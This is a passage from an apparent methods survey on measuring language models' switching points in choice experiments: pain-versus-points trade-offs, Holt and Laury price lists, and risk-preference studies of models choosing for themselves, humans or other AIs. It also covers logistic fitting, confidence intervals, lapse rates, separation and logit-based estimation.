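| Command R+ | 49 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 43 | 12 | 17 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
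| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 44 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ switched within the range. Keeling and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's choices and took the switching point as −β₀/β₁, where β₀ is the intercept and β₁ the slope. The counts and the reported slopes imply switching points of about 2.9 for Claude, 3.2 for GPT-4o and 6 for Command R+. Claude and GPT-4o gave similar answers at level 3, and the difference between their counts (15 and 20) could easily be chance. They differed more at level 4, because GPT-4o's curve was less steep.

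Llama responded to the pain level but still chose 3 more than half the time at level 10. GPT-4o mini mostly avoided the pain even at level 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 and Claude 3 Opus avoided it every time. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught some models to avoid any mention of pain, which could hide a more graded response. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, often chose 1, which gives fewer points than 2 and avoids no more pain.

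The verbal scale gave different results. GPT-4o accepted pain rated 1 out of 10 in 48 of 50 answers but avoided "extremely mild" pain in 45 of 50. Command R+ stopped choosing 3 when the pain went from "intense" to "very intense", but chose it again when the pain was "excruciating". Some models seem to have misread the order of the descriptions, perhaps because the word "extremely" made mild pain sound severe. Numbers have a clear order, but models may interpret the gap between levels 2 and 3 differently.

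In a second experiment, choosing 2 brought a feeling of pleasure. GPT-4o and Command R+ switched from points to pleasure on both scales, and GPT-4o mini did so on the verbal scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose the points. A model's response to a penalty therefore doesn't predict its response to a reward.

Keeling and colleagues don't treat these switches as proof that a model feels anything. A model could represent how pain motivates people and imitate the resulting choices without having any such motive itself. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reuses the same prompts to trace how the decision forms inside a model.

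Later studies replaced the pain scale with quantities easier to interpret. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) defines the price of an inconvenience as the payment at which a model accepts it half the time. For a painful stimulus at half a person's tolerance limit, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began accepting at €1 to €5. GPT-4o required almost €150, and Mixtral refused every payment offered. A sweep can detect differences this large even when its payment levels are widely spaced.

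Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the points game but replaced pain with consequences that could apply to an AI system, such as reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown and deletion. They also offered free time as a reward. Each consequence had an intensity from 0 to 10, and they used the zero level to check whether a model was reacting to the consequence or only to its mention. They collected 50 answers at each level.

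Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, 23 showed a statistically significant relationship between intensity and choice, and 15 had a fitted switching point within the range. Only 5 met the study's criteria for coherent preferences, which also considered how much the choices changed and whether they changed in an orderly way. Most of the fitted switching points therefore came from models whose choices changed too little or too erratically for those points to be very informative.

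## Using multiple price lists

Economists have mostly used multiple price lists to measure how people respond to risk. Because one option improves from row to row, a person with stable preferences should switch to it only once.

### The Holt and Laury list

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, popularized the format with ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In each row, both lotteries had the same chance of paying their higher prize:

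| Row | Chance of higher prize | Expected payoff, safe | Expected payoff, risky | Safe minus risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.640 | $0.475 | $1.165 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.680 | $0.850 | $0.830 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.720 | $1.225 | $0.495 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.760 | $1.600 | $0.160 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.800 | $1.975 | −$0.175 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.840 | $2.350 | −$0.510 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.880 | $2.725 | −$0.845 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.920 | $3.100 | −$1.180 |
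| 9 | 90% | $1.960 | $3.475 | −$1.515 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.000 | $3.850 | −$1.850 |

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the expected payoff, chooses the safe lottery in rows 1 to 4 and the risky one from row 5 onward. Someone who switches later is risk-averse, because they accept a lower expected payoff to avoid the risky lottery's larger spread. Someone who switches earlier is risk-seeking. In row 10 the risky lottery pays $3.85 for certain, so choosing the safe one there suggests a mistake.

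The row where a person switches gives a range for their risk aversion. Holt and Laury used the utility function u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r is 0 for a risk-neutral person and increases with risk aversion. Four safe choices imply an r between −0.15 and 0.15, five imply 0.15 to 0.41, and six imply 0.41 to 0.68. About two thirds of people made more than four safe choices. Multiplying the prizes by 20 made no significant difference when the money was hypothetical, but when Holt and Laury paid the larger prizes in real money, the proportion making more than four safe choices rose to 81%.

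### A list for the prisoner's dilemma

To make a list for agents A and B, the experimenter gives each value of T its own row. The simplest version tells the agent that the other player has already cooperated. Under the altruism model, the last row in which the agent cooperates then gives a range for *a*, the weight it puts on the other player's points:

| Row | T | Weight *a* if the agent last cooperates here |
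|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 5 | 4.75 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| 6 | 5.25 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| 7 | 5.75 | above 0.92 |

A selfish agent cooperates only in row 1, where defecting earns less than 3 points. The later an agent switches to defecting, the more it is willing to give up for the other player. Row 1 is also a check that the agent understands the payoffs.

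If A and B never made mistakes, both would cooperate in rows 1 to 3 and defect from row 4 onward, because no row falls between their switching points of 3.9 and 4.2. With rows 0.5 apart and a random starting point, a row would fall in that gap 60% of the time (0.3/0.5). Rows less than 0.3 apart would always separate the two agents. An adaptive search, such as the repeated halving that Echenique and Prasad (2019) analyze in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, can place closely spaced rows only where they are needed.

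If one prompt contains all the rows, it should say that each row is a separate game with a different player. Otherwise the agent may treat the list as a repeated game and cooperate in early rows to keep the other player cooperating in later ones.

### All rows together or one at a time

Showing all the rows together takes fewer calls than giving each row its own call. With 11 rows and 50 repetitions, it takes 50 calls instead of 550.

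A joint list also encourages consistent answers, and some prompts require them. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024) uses a prompt that shows the model a 14-row list and has it report only the last row in which it chooses option A. The model has to switch exactly once, even if its answers to the separate rows would have been inconsistent. The reported row must also be between 1 and 13, so the model can't choose the same option in every row.

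People sometimes choose differently when a choice is part of a list than when they see it alone. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018) offered online workers either $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. The share taking the gamble was 23% when workers saw this choice alone and 45% when it was row 11 of a 26-row list. In a second version, workers chose between a 50% chance of $3 and a 40% chance of $4. The share choosing the riskier option was 30% alone and 38% in the list, a difference that could be due to chance.

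Freeman and colleagues attribute the first result to the payment rule. They paid participants for one randomly chosen row, so someone who had gambled in other rows could not guarantee themselves $3, and the "certain" option became less appealing. A language model could reason the same way if its prompt describes a random payment, so the prompts in a comparison should either all describe the same payment rule or all omit it.

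*Separated decisions* (Brown and Healy, 2018) also found that a single list distorted people's choices. Shuffling the rows and showing each on its own screen removed the distortion, but people then switched back and forth more often.

An agent that sees the whole list may also be drawn to the middle row, as if the experimenter had centered the list on a sensible answer. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006) conclude in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats* that price lists are subject to framing effects but that a suitable design can control for them. For example, the experimenter can run one list with T from 2.75 to 5.75 and another that stops at 4.75. If the switching point is lower on the shorter list, the range is influencing the answer.

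Finally, a joint list can make the arithmetic easier. The agent can work out one cutoff and apply it to every row, while an agent that sees one row and must answer immediately may rely on a rough impression.

Asking about each row in a new conversation is usually better for comparing models. A joint list is still a quick way to find the range that the separate questions should cover.

### When an agent switches more than once

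Multiple switching means an agent goes back to its first option after leaving it. In Holt and Laury's first list, 28 of 212 people did this. Most of them still had a clear dividing point, with only a few stray answers on either side.

An agent can switch more than once without having inconsistent preferences. If agent A answered each of the seven rows once, in separate calls, it would have about a 15% chance of switching more than once. With rows 0.1 apart over the same range, the chance would be about 93%, because many more rows would fall where A is nearly indifferent. The number of extra switches is therefore a poor way to compare agents that answered different lists.

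Other causes of multiple switching are more serious. *Multiple-switching behavior in choice-list elicitation of risk preference* (2022) distinguishes regular from irregular switching. People who switched more irregularly more often chose options that were worse in every respect, while those who switched more regularly were more likely to randomize deliberately when a question was repeated. In *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, Yu, Zhang and Zuo introduced a nudge that reduced multiple switching and improved the quality of people's decisions, which suggests that some people had misunderstood the task.

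Forcing a single switch would hide all of these causes, and discarding every agent that switches back would remove some that are only noisy. Holt and Laury kept every subject and counted each one's safe choices. The same method works for the game list. Agent A would cooperate in 2.8 of the seven rows on average. Multiplying 2.8 by the row spacing of 0.5 and adding 2.5, which is half a step below the first row, gives 3.9, A's true switching point.

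Counting doesn't correct for row order. Jack, McDermott and Sautmann found significant order effects in a choice experiment in South Africa (*Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*). They recommend randomizing the order and fitting a statistical model that allows for bias and error.

### A price list for language models

In November 2026, researchers at Rethink Priorities published *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues), a large price-list study of language models. Models chose between a sure amount of tokens (abstract points, not word fragments) and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The sure amount ran from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of 1, and the researchers repeated each choice 50 times.

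They then fitted a logistic curve to estimate each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the model values the same as the gamble. Because the gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates risk aversion.

Successive generations of OpenAI's models moved toward risk neutrality. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1, and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models moved less steadily, and the nano version of GPT-5.4, for example, was still at 7.06. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were close to risk neutrality.

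The earlier models came closer to the expected value when they saw all eleven sure amounts together than when they saw each in a separate context, and also when they explained their reasoning before answering. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both conditions make the expected value easier to calculate.

The design allows another explanation for the effect of the joint list. The middle sure amount was 10 tokens, the gamble's expected value, so a model that tends to switch at the middle row would also look risk-neutral. The benefit of written reasoning favors the arithmetic explanation, but a joint list running from 2 to 12 tokens would help distinguish the two. A model that calculates the expected value would still switch near 10, while one that favors the middle row would switch closer to 7.

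Better arithmetic is probably not the main reason newer models are more risk-neutral. In a separate analysis of realistic scenarios, most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the answers that went against it, and they rarely miscalculated. The older models were more likely to let details of the scenario outweigh the numbers.

### How stable the answers were

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested four recent models on many versions of the same choice. The table gives their results in tokens. The first row is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent across repeated answers to the same prompt. The other rows show the largest shift in the certainty equivalent when one feature changed. The figures for the 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences exclude the most variable fifth of the results.

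| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

A larger number means a less stable model, so Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four by a wide margin. The paper mistakenly reverses this comparison in one sentence, calling Claude "substantially more stable than the other models", but elsewhere it correctly describes the other three as nearly perfectly stable.

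Claude's largest shift, 1.46 tokens, came from whether the questions were presented jointly or separately. An experimenter who showed one model a joint list and another model separate questions could therefore find a gap between them that comes entirely from the format.

A model's preferences could have shifted slightly despite the zeros. A model that takes the gamble every time at 9 tokens and the sure amount every time at 10 could have a threshold anywhere between them. If a new wording moved its threshold from 9.2 to 9.8, none of its answers would change.

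*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives a reason to expect such hidden shifts. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments and read the internal scores of the open-weight ones. Changing an option's position, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The order of preference stayed fairly stable, so the shifts affected choices only when a model was nearly indifferent between the options.

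### Choosing for oneself, a human or another AI

In another part of the study, Mikaelson and colleagues told nine models to choose for themselves, on behalf of a human, or on behalf of another AI. These are the estimated certainty equivalents in tokens, starting with the model that was most cautious for a human:

| Model | For a human | For itself | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7.76 | 9.60 | 9.18 |
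| Claude Opus 5 | 7.98 | 9.10 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.34 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.10 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.46 | 9.64 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.48 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.58 | 10.44 | 9.86 |

Five of the nine models switched at different points depending on who received the payoff, and the other four showed no reliable difference. All five were most cautious when choosing for a human. Kimi switched 1.82 tokens earlier for a human than for itself, GLM 1.14, Claude Opus 1.10, Llama 0.84 and Gemini 0.39. Claude Opus was slightly more cautious for itself than for another AI, while Kimi and Llama were more cautious for the other AI.

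The researchers then attached consequences to the tokens. For an AI, more tokens meant more computing hardware or stronger steering toward helpful behavior. For a human, each token was worth $10. Of the 42 comparisons that passed the study's quality checks, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them toward the sure amount. Claude Opus became 0.51 to 1.18 tokens more cautious in all four AI conditions but barely changed for a human, for whom it was already cautious. GPT-5.6 showed no measurable change in any condition.

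The quality checks removed choice curves with clear reversals. The share of sure choices should rise with the sure amount, so a curve failed if that share fell from one rung to the next by more than 5 percentage points and more than 2.25 standard errors. With 50 answers per rung, a fall from 25 sure choices to 14 would count as a reversal, but a fall from 25 to 15 would not. This rule excluded the largest apparent shift in the experiment, 4.13 tokens for Qwen.

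The study also excluded Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused too many questions. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt listed the gamble first and 1% of the time when the sure amount came first. Experimenters should therefore report refusals separately for each option order.

### Why several models score 9.5

When choosing for themselves, Sonnet, GPT-5.6, Qwen and Gemini all had an estimate of 9.50, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98. Each took the gamble at the 9-token rung and the sure amount at the 10-token rung. Any very steep curve that crosses 50% between those rungs fits these answers almost perfectly, so the estimate falls in the middle and the interval covers nearly the whole gap.

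More repetitions would not narrow this interval, because models with thresholds of 9.1 and 9.9 would both still gamble every time at 9 and take the sure amount every time at 10. Only rungs between 9 and 10 could separate them. GLM's estimate was also 9.50, but its interval ran only from 9.35 to 9.65 because its answers changed more gradually, and the mix of answers at neighboring rungs helped locate its threshold.

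Agents A and B also switch gradually, so repeated trials would tell them apart even on the seven-row list, which has no row between 3.9 and 4.2. At T = 3.75, A cooperates 65% of the time and B 86%. At T = 4.25, the rates are 20% and 45%. Row spacing matters most for agents that switch sharply, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that most of the frontier models they tested did.

A risk-neutral agent can also produce an estimate of 9.5. At 10 tokens, the sure amount equals the gamble's expected value, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent, and its estimate depends on how it breaks the tie. If it takes the sure amount, its last gamble is at 9 and the fitted curve crosses 50% at 9.5. If it takes the gamble, the curve crosses at 10.5, and if it splits its answers evenly, the curve crosses at 10.

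Tie-breaking could explain Llama's apparent response to the beneficiary. Its estimates of 10.44 when choosing for itself and 9.58 when choosing for a human are close to the two values a risk-neutral agent can produce, depending on how it breaks the tie. Llama does treat the beneficiaries differently, but perhaps only when the options are equally good. Tie-breaking can't explain the results for Kimi, Claude Opus and GLM, which often took sure amounts well below 10 when choosing for a human.

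The coarse rungs also leave the size of Gemini's shift uncertain. Its threshold was about 9.1 when it chose for a human and between 9 and 10 when it chose for itself. The reported difference of 0.39 tokens assumes the second threshold was in the middle of that range, but the true difference could be as large as about 0.9, or close to zero. For GPT-5.6, the study reports shifts of zero with intervals of only about −0.18 to 0.16 tokens, but these estimates also depend on where the fitted curve falls between two rungs. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat one rung as the resolution of their list. In their overall profiles, they classify a model as risk-averse in a given condition only if its interval is more than half a rung below neutrality, because tie-breaking alone can move the estimate by up to half a rung.

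Finer rungs do not always reveal a difference. In one set of gambles, the two outcomes were only 15% above and below the expected value, and the reported estimates imply that the rungs were spaced at about 1.25% of the expected value. GPT-5.6 and Gemini still both switched at the last rung before the expected value, so they remained indistinguishable.

GPT-5.6 and Gemini did differ in an experiment with 41 dollar amounts, spaced 2.5% of the expected value apart. At an expected value of $10, GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral, while Gemini accepted about 5% less than the expected value to avoid the gamble. Tie-breaking could account for a discount of only 1.25% on this list. At $10 million, the discounts grew to about 8% for GPT-5.6 and 15% for Gemini. The finer spacing may not be the only reason the models differed, because the prompt was also different from the one in the token experiment and stated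 the gamble's expected value.

Ties can distort a game list as well. When the other player has already cooperated, a selfish agent is indifferent at T = 3 because cooperating and defecting both give it 3 points. With rungs at 2.5, 3 and 3.5, two selfish agents that broke the tie differently would appear to switch at 2.75 and 3.25. If the rungs were instead at 2.75 and 3.25, there would be no tie, and both agents would switch between them.

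## Estimating the switching point from choices

Fixed sweeps and price lists both give a count of cooperative answers at each rung. Experimenters usually estimate the switching point by fitting a logistic curve to these counts by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values of T* and k that make the observed answers most probable.

### Fitting the curve

Suppose agent A plays 20 times at each of five rungs, with these invented results:

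| T | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperated | 19 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Fitted count | 18.9 | 16.4 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

If a candidate curve gives a probability p of cooperating at some rung, and the agent cooperated y times in n calls, that rung contributes

y ln(p) + (n − y) ln(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood. With T* = 3.9 and k = 4, for example, p is 0.769 at T = 3.6, and the rung contributes 16 ln(0.769) + 4 ln(0.231), or about −10.1. The five contributions add up to −44.67. Agent B's values, T* = 4.2 and k = 4, give −51.87, a worse fit.

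A computer adjusts T* and k until no change raises the log-likelihood, which here reaches −44.25 at T* = 3.95 and k = 4.39. The data are about 2,000 times as probable under the fitted curve as under B's, but only 1.5 times as probable as under A's true curve, so they can't rule out A's true values.

Standard software for logistic regression would report an intercept of b₀ = 17.33 and a slope of b₁ = −4.39. The switching point is again −b₀/b₁, and the steepness is −b₁.

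### Three kinds of interval

The quickest way to get a confidence interval is the delta method. It approximates the ratio of b₀ and b₁ as a linear function of both near the estimate, then calculates the ratio's standard error from their variances and covariance, which the software provides. For agent A, the standard error is 0.061 and the 95% interval for T* is 3.83 to 4.07.

A profile-likelihood interval takes more computing than the delta method. The computer fixes T* at a trial value, finds the best k for that value, and records the log-likelihood. The interval contains every T* whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. For agent A, both methods give an interval for T* of 3.83 to 4.07. For steepness, the delta method gives 2.8 to 6.0 and the profile method gives 2.9 to 6.2. The profile interval has a higher upper limit because very steep curves are hard to tell apart.

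The third method, the bootstrap, simulates the experiment many times. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II*, recommend it for perception experiments, which typically have 4 to 10 stimulus levels and 20 to 100 trials at each. They warn that methods relying on large samples, such as the delta method, can be badly wrong with so little data. Their version, the parametric bootstrap, generates perhaps 2,000 artificial data sets from the fitted curve and fits a new curve to each. The middle 95% of the new thresholds form the interval. The non-parametric version resamples the actual answers at each rung instead.

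The parametric bootstrap assumes that estimates vary about as much around the fitted curve as they would around the true one. To check this, Wichmann and Hill repeat the simulation from eight nearby curves and keep the widest of the nine intervals.

### Answers unrelated to the payoff

An agent may occasionally give an answer that has nothing to do with T, for instance because it misread the table. Psychologists call these answers lapses. Two extra numbers allow for them:

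probability of cooperating = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + exp(k(T − T*)))

Here γ is the share of calls in which the agent cooperates whatever the payoff, and λ is the share in which it defects whatever the payoff. The curve then falls from 1 − λ to γ instead of from 1 to 0.

Suppose the experimenter adds 20 calls at T = 5.9, bringing the total to 120. If A defects every time, the fit hardly changes. If A cooperates once, fitting a curve without lapses reduces the steepness k by almost a quarter, from 4.39 to 3.35, and raises T* from 3.95 to 3.97. The original curve gives cooperation at T = 5.9 a probability of about 1 in 5,000, and the fit can raise that probability only by flattening the whole curve. If γ can vary, the fit accounts for the stray answer with a lapse rate of about 4%, and k rises to about 4.6.

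Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give a similar example from a visual detection task with six blocks of 50 trials. One mistake on an easy stimulus cut the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, and fitting a curve with a lapse rate restored it to 1.062. In their simulations, assuming no lapses made the estimated slope up to 30% too low. Adding trials didn't reduce this bias, but it did narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong value. They recommend estimating the lapse rate but limiting it to between 0 and 6%.

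Later work disputes how well that remedy works. In *The psychometric function: The lapse rate revisited* (2012), Nicolaas Prins confirmed the original bias but found that threshold and slope estimates remained significantly biased even when the lapse rate was free to vary. An example from the Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* shows one reason. After 3,000 simulated trials at five stimulus levels, the data contained almost no information about the lapse rate, because no level was extreme enough for a wrong answer to be clearly a lapse.

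The solution is to include some questions far from the switching point. In the prisoner's dilemma sweep, rungs at 5.5 and 5.9 can measure γ. The comprehension question at T = 2.5 can measure λ, since agent A's curve predicts 99.6% cooperation there. The Palamedes Toolbox page also suggests estimating one lapse rate for several conditions together. That is reasonable for several prompt versions given to one model, but two models may well have different lapse rates.

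With lapses, "switching point" can mean either the point where the agent cooperates half the time or the midpoint of the underlying logistic curve. If γ is 10% and λ is zero, the agent cooperates half the time where the curve is at 44%. SAS's *The PROBIT Procedure* notes the equivalent problem in dose-response studies. For agent A, the first point would be 3.96 and the second 3.90. Either is usable, but a comparison should use the same one for both agents.

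Steepness and lapse rates may also depend on the stakes. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) models a decision-maker for whom information is costly. In its simulated example, larger incentives make the curve steeper and lapses rarer but leave the threshold about the same.

### Perfect steps and flat curves

A very consistent agent may cooperate in all 20 calls at T = 3.8 and in none of 20 at T = 4.0. Statisticians call this separation, and Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019) explain that maximum-likelihood estimates may then not exist. If T* is 3.9, the probability of these 40 answers is 0.6% with k = 20, 76% with k = 50 and 99.8% with k = 100. It keeps rising as k grows, so no value of k is best. Any other T* between 3.8 and 4.0 fits equally well once k is large enough.

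The software may still print a threshold, usually with a warning and an enormous standard error. The documentation *Detect/check for separation and infinite maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression* describes a test for the problem and an alternative estimator, devised by the statistician David Firth, that always gives finite values. But like the estimates of 9.5 in the price list, these values would reflect only where the rungs are, so the experimenter should report the interval from 3.8 to 4.0. A non-parametric bootstrap is particularly misleading here, because resampling 20 identical answers always gives the same 20 answers and the resulting interval would have no width.

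If an agent still cooperates in most calls at the highest rung, the fitted curve may cross 50% beyond that rung, but the estimate then depends on the curve keeping its shape where there are no data. It is safer to report only that T* lies above the highest rung.

A flat curve near 50% is easier to misread. Suppose an agent that ignores the payoffs cooperates 11, 9, 10, 9 and 10 times at the same five rungs. The fit gives T* = 3.6 and k = 0.13, and the delta method gives an interval of 0 to 7.2 for T*. But a curve with k = 0, which has no switching point, has a log-likelihood only 0.06 lower. The profile-likelihood interval therefore includes every possible value of T*, as it should for an agent that ignores the payoffs. Before interpreting a threshold, the experimenter should check that the interval for k excludes zero.

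### Curves that cross twice

A single logistic curve can't describe an agent that crosses 50% twice, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when Kundu and colleagues varied the similarity score. Vision researchers face the same problem because people perceive depth best when the difference between the two eyes' images is neither too small nor too large. *Recovery of depth perception in adults with abnormal binocular vision* fits the sum of a rising curve and a falling one, giving a separate threshold on each side. Some of the upper thresholds were unreliable because of too few measurements at large differences, and the researchers excluded all the upper thresholds from further analysis.

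Haiku's sweep had only two rungs beyond its peak at 80% similarity, so its second crossing would be hard to locate too. More rungs would help, and the two crossings are best reported separately.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

Buchanan and Foster exclude invalid replies from both the number of choices and the total, and report them separately. Repeating a call until the agent gives a valid answer produces the same proportions. Both methods work if refusing is unrelated to what the agent would have chosen.

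Suppose instead that agent A refuses in half the calls where it would otherwise have defected. At every T, the odds of cooperating among the remaining answers are then twice what they were. This raises the fitted switching point by ln(2)/4, or 0.17, to 4.07, more than halfway to B's. Counting every refusal first as a defection and then as a cooperation bounds how far refusals could have moved the result. Here, the first count gives a switching point of 3.9, and the second keeps the cooperation rate above 50% at every T. When refusals are this common, choices alone can't give a reliable switching point.

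### Reading the threshold from token probabilities

With open-weight models and some commercial ones, the experimenter can read the probability of each possible answer token. If the model answers immediately with one token, the experimenter doesn't need to sample. The switching point is the payoff at which the tokens for cooperating and defecting have equal logits. For agent A at a temperature of 1, the logit difference is 0.4 at T = 3.8 and −0.8 at T = 4.1. A straight line between these values reaches zero at T = 3.9. Two calls are enough if the relationship is linear, which the experimenter can check with a few more rungs.

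Evidence from visual tasks suggests the two methods agree. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model make judgments such as which of two patches had higher contrast. The logit difference rose almost linearly with the strength of the evidence and reached zero near the 50% point of a curve fitted to the choices. However, a switching point estimated this way also reflects the model's biases. In a task where a circle's size decided the correct answer, the model favored one answer so strongly that it chose the other only about 12.5% of the time when the evidence was evenly balanced.

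One answer can also correspond to several tokens, such as "A" with and without a leading space, so Buchanan and Foster add up the variants' probabilities. They also present every choice in both orders and average the results, because a preference for the first option adds to the logit difference in one order and subtracts from it in the other. The correction can be large. In their tests, Qwen 3 14B gave the first option an average advantage of 1.38 logits. For an agent with k = 4, this would raise T* by 0.35 when cooperating came first and lower it by 0.35 when it came second.

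If choices are sampled, pooling the two orders would leave the estimate of T* about right but flatten the curve, reducing its steepness at the midpoint from 4 to about 2.6. The experimenter can avoid this by adding a term for option order to the regression.

### The random utility representation

Economists often describe an inconsistent chooser with a random utility model. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the person takes whichever total is higher on that occasion. Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model answering with a single token fits this description exactly:

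Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, τ is the sampling temperature, and each εᵢ is an independent shock from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. To find how often token i wins, the proof holds its shock fixed and calculates the probability that every other total falls below it. The shocks are independent, so this is a product of one factor for each rival token. Averaging over all possible values of the fixed shock then gives

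P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

which is the formula that models already use to choose tokens. In a study of people, an economist has to infer the utilities from choices and assume a distribution for the shocks. In an open-weight model, the utilities are directly visible as logits. Calling them utilities doesn't make them stable preferences, though, so Buchanan and Foster test that separately.

### What temperature changes

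If the logit difference between cooperating and defecting is c(T* − T), the choice curve at temperature τ has steepness k = c/τ. This is why changing the temperature in the earlier examples altered the steepness of agents A and B but not their switching points. Varying the temperature provides no new information about a single-token threshold, but it can serve as a check, because T* and the product of τ and the fitted k should both stay constant.

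The top-p setting also matters because it discards unlikely tokens before sampling. With top-p at 0.9, an agent with a 92% chance of choosing an option would choose it every time, which would make the ends of the curve artificially flat. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1, which discards nothing.

These results fail when a model reasons before it answers, because temperature also affects the reasoning. Suppose that, at some value of T, the first word of the reasoning determines the choice. At a temperature of 1, one opening word has a probability of 40% and leads to cooperation, while two others have 30% each and lead to defection, so the agent cooperates 40% of the time. The cooperation rate rises to 47% at a temperature of 0.5, to 61% at 0.25, and approaches 100% near zero, because the cooperative opening is the most likely single word. The majority choice at this T has changed from defection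 to cooperation, so the switching point must have moved. The experimenter also cannot find the switching point from the final token's probability, which describes the choice only after one particular line of reasoning, and has to sample complete answers instead.

Buchanan and Foster tested four small models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made choices more consistent, but it also changed the models' preferences. Estimated risk aversion fell by over 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. Position bias grew in all four, and in Qwen it switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second.

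### Estimates for twelve models

In their main experiment, Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, each described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

and that the logit difference is κ times the difference in V. A larger β means more risk aversion. The scale κ acts as the steepness. They read the logits of seven open-weight models and asked five commercial models about 800 choices, 20 times each.

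The table converts β into a switching point, the return at which a portfolio with a 20% standard deviation becomes as attractive as one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation. The last two columns are indices from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model passed the test perfectly.

| Model | β | κ | Switching return | Identical options | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.31 | 5.9% | 0.01 | 0.64 |
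| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.63 | 6.0% | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 6.3% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.49 | 6.3% | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.04 | 6.3% | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 1.48 | 6.4% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.16 | 6.5% | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 6.6% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 7.3% | 0.01 | 0.30 |
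| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.25 | 7.6% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.04 | 8.1% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.10 | 9.1% | 0.09 | 0.82 |

(For the five commercial models, rounding in the published β could move the switching return by up to about 0.2 percentage points.)

All twelve models were risk-averse. The steepness of their choice curves varied far more than their switching points did. Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 70B would switch at nearly the same return, but Gemma's choices would change about nine times as sharply around that point.

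### Tests of invariance and irrelevant alternatives

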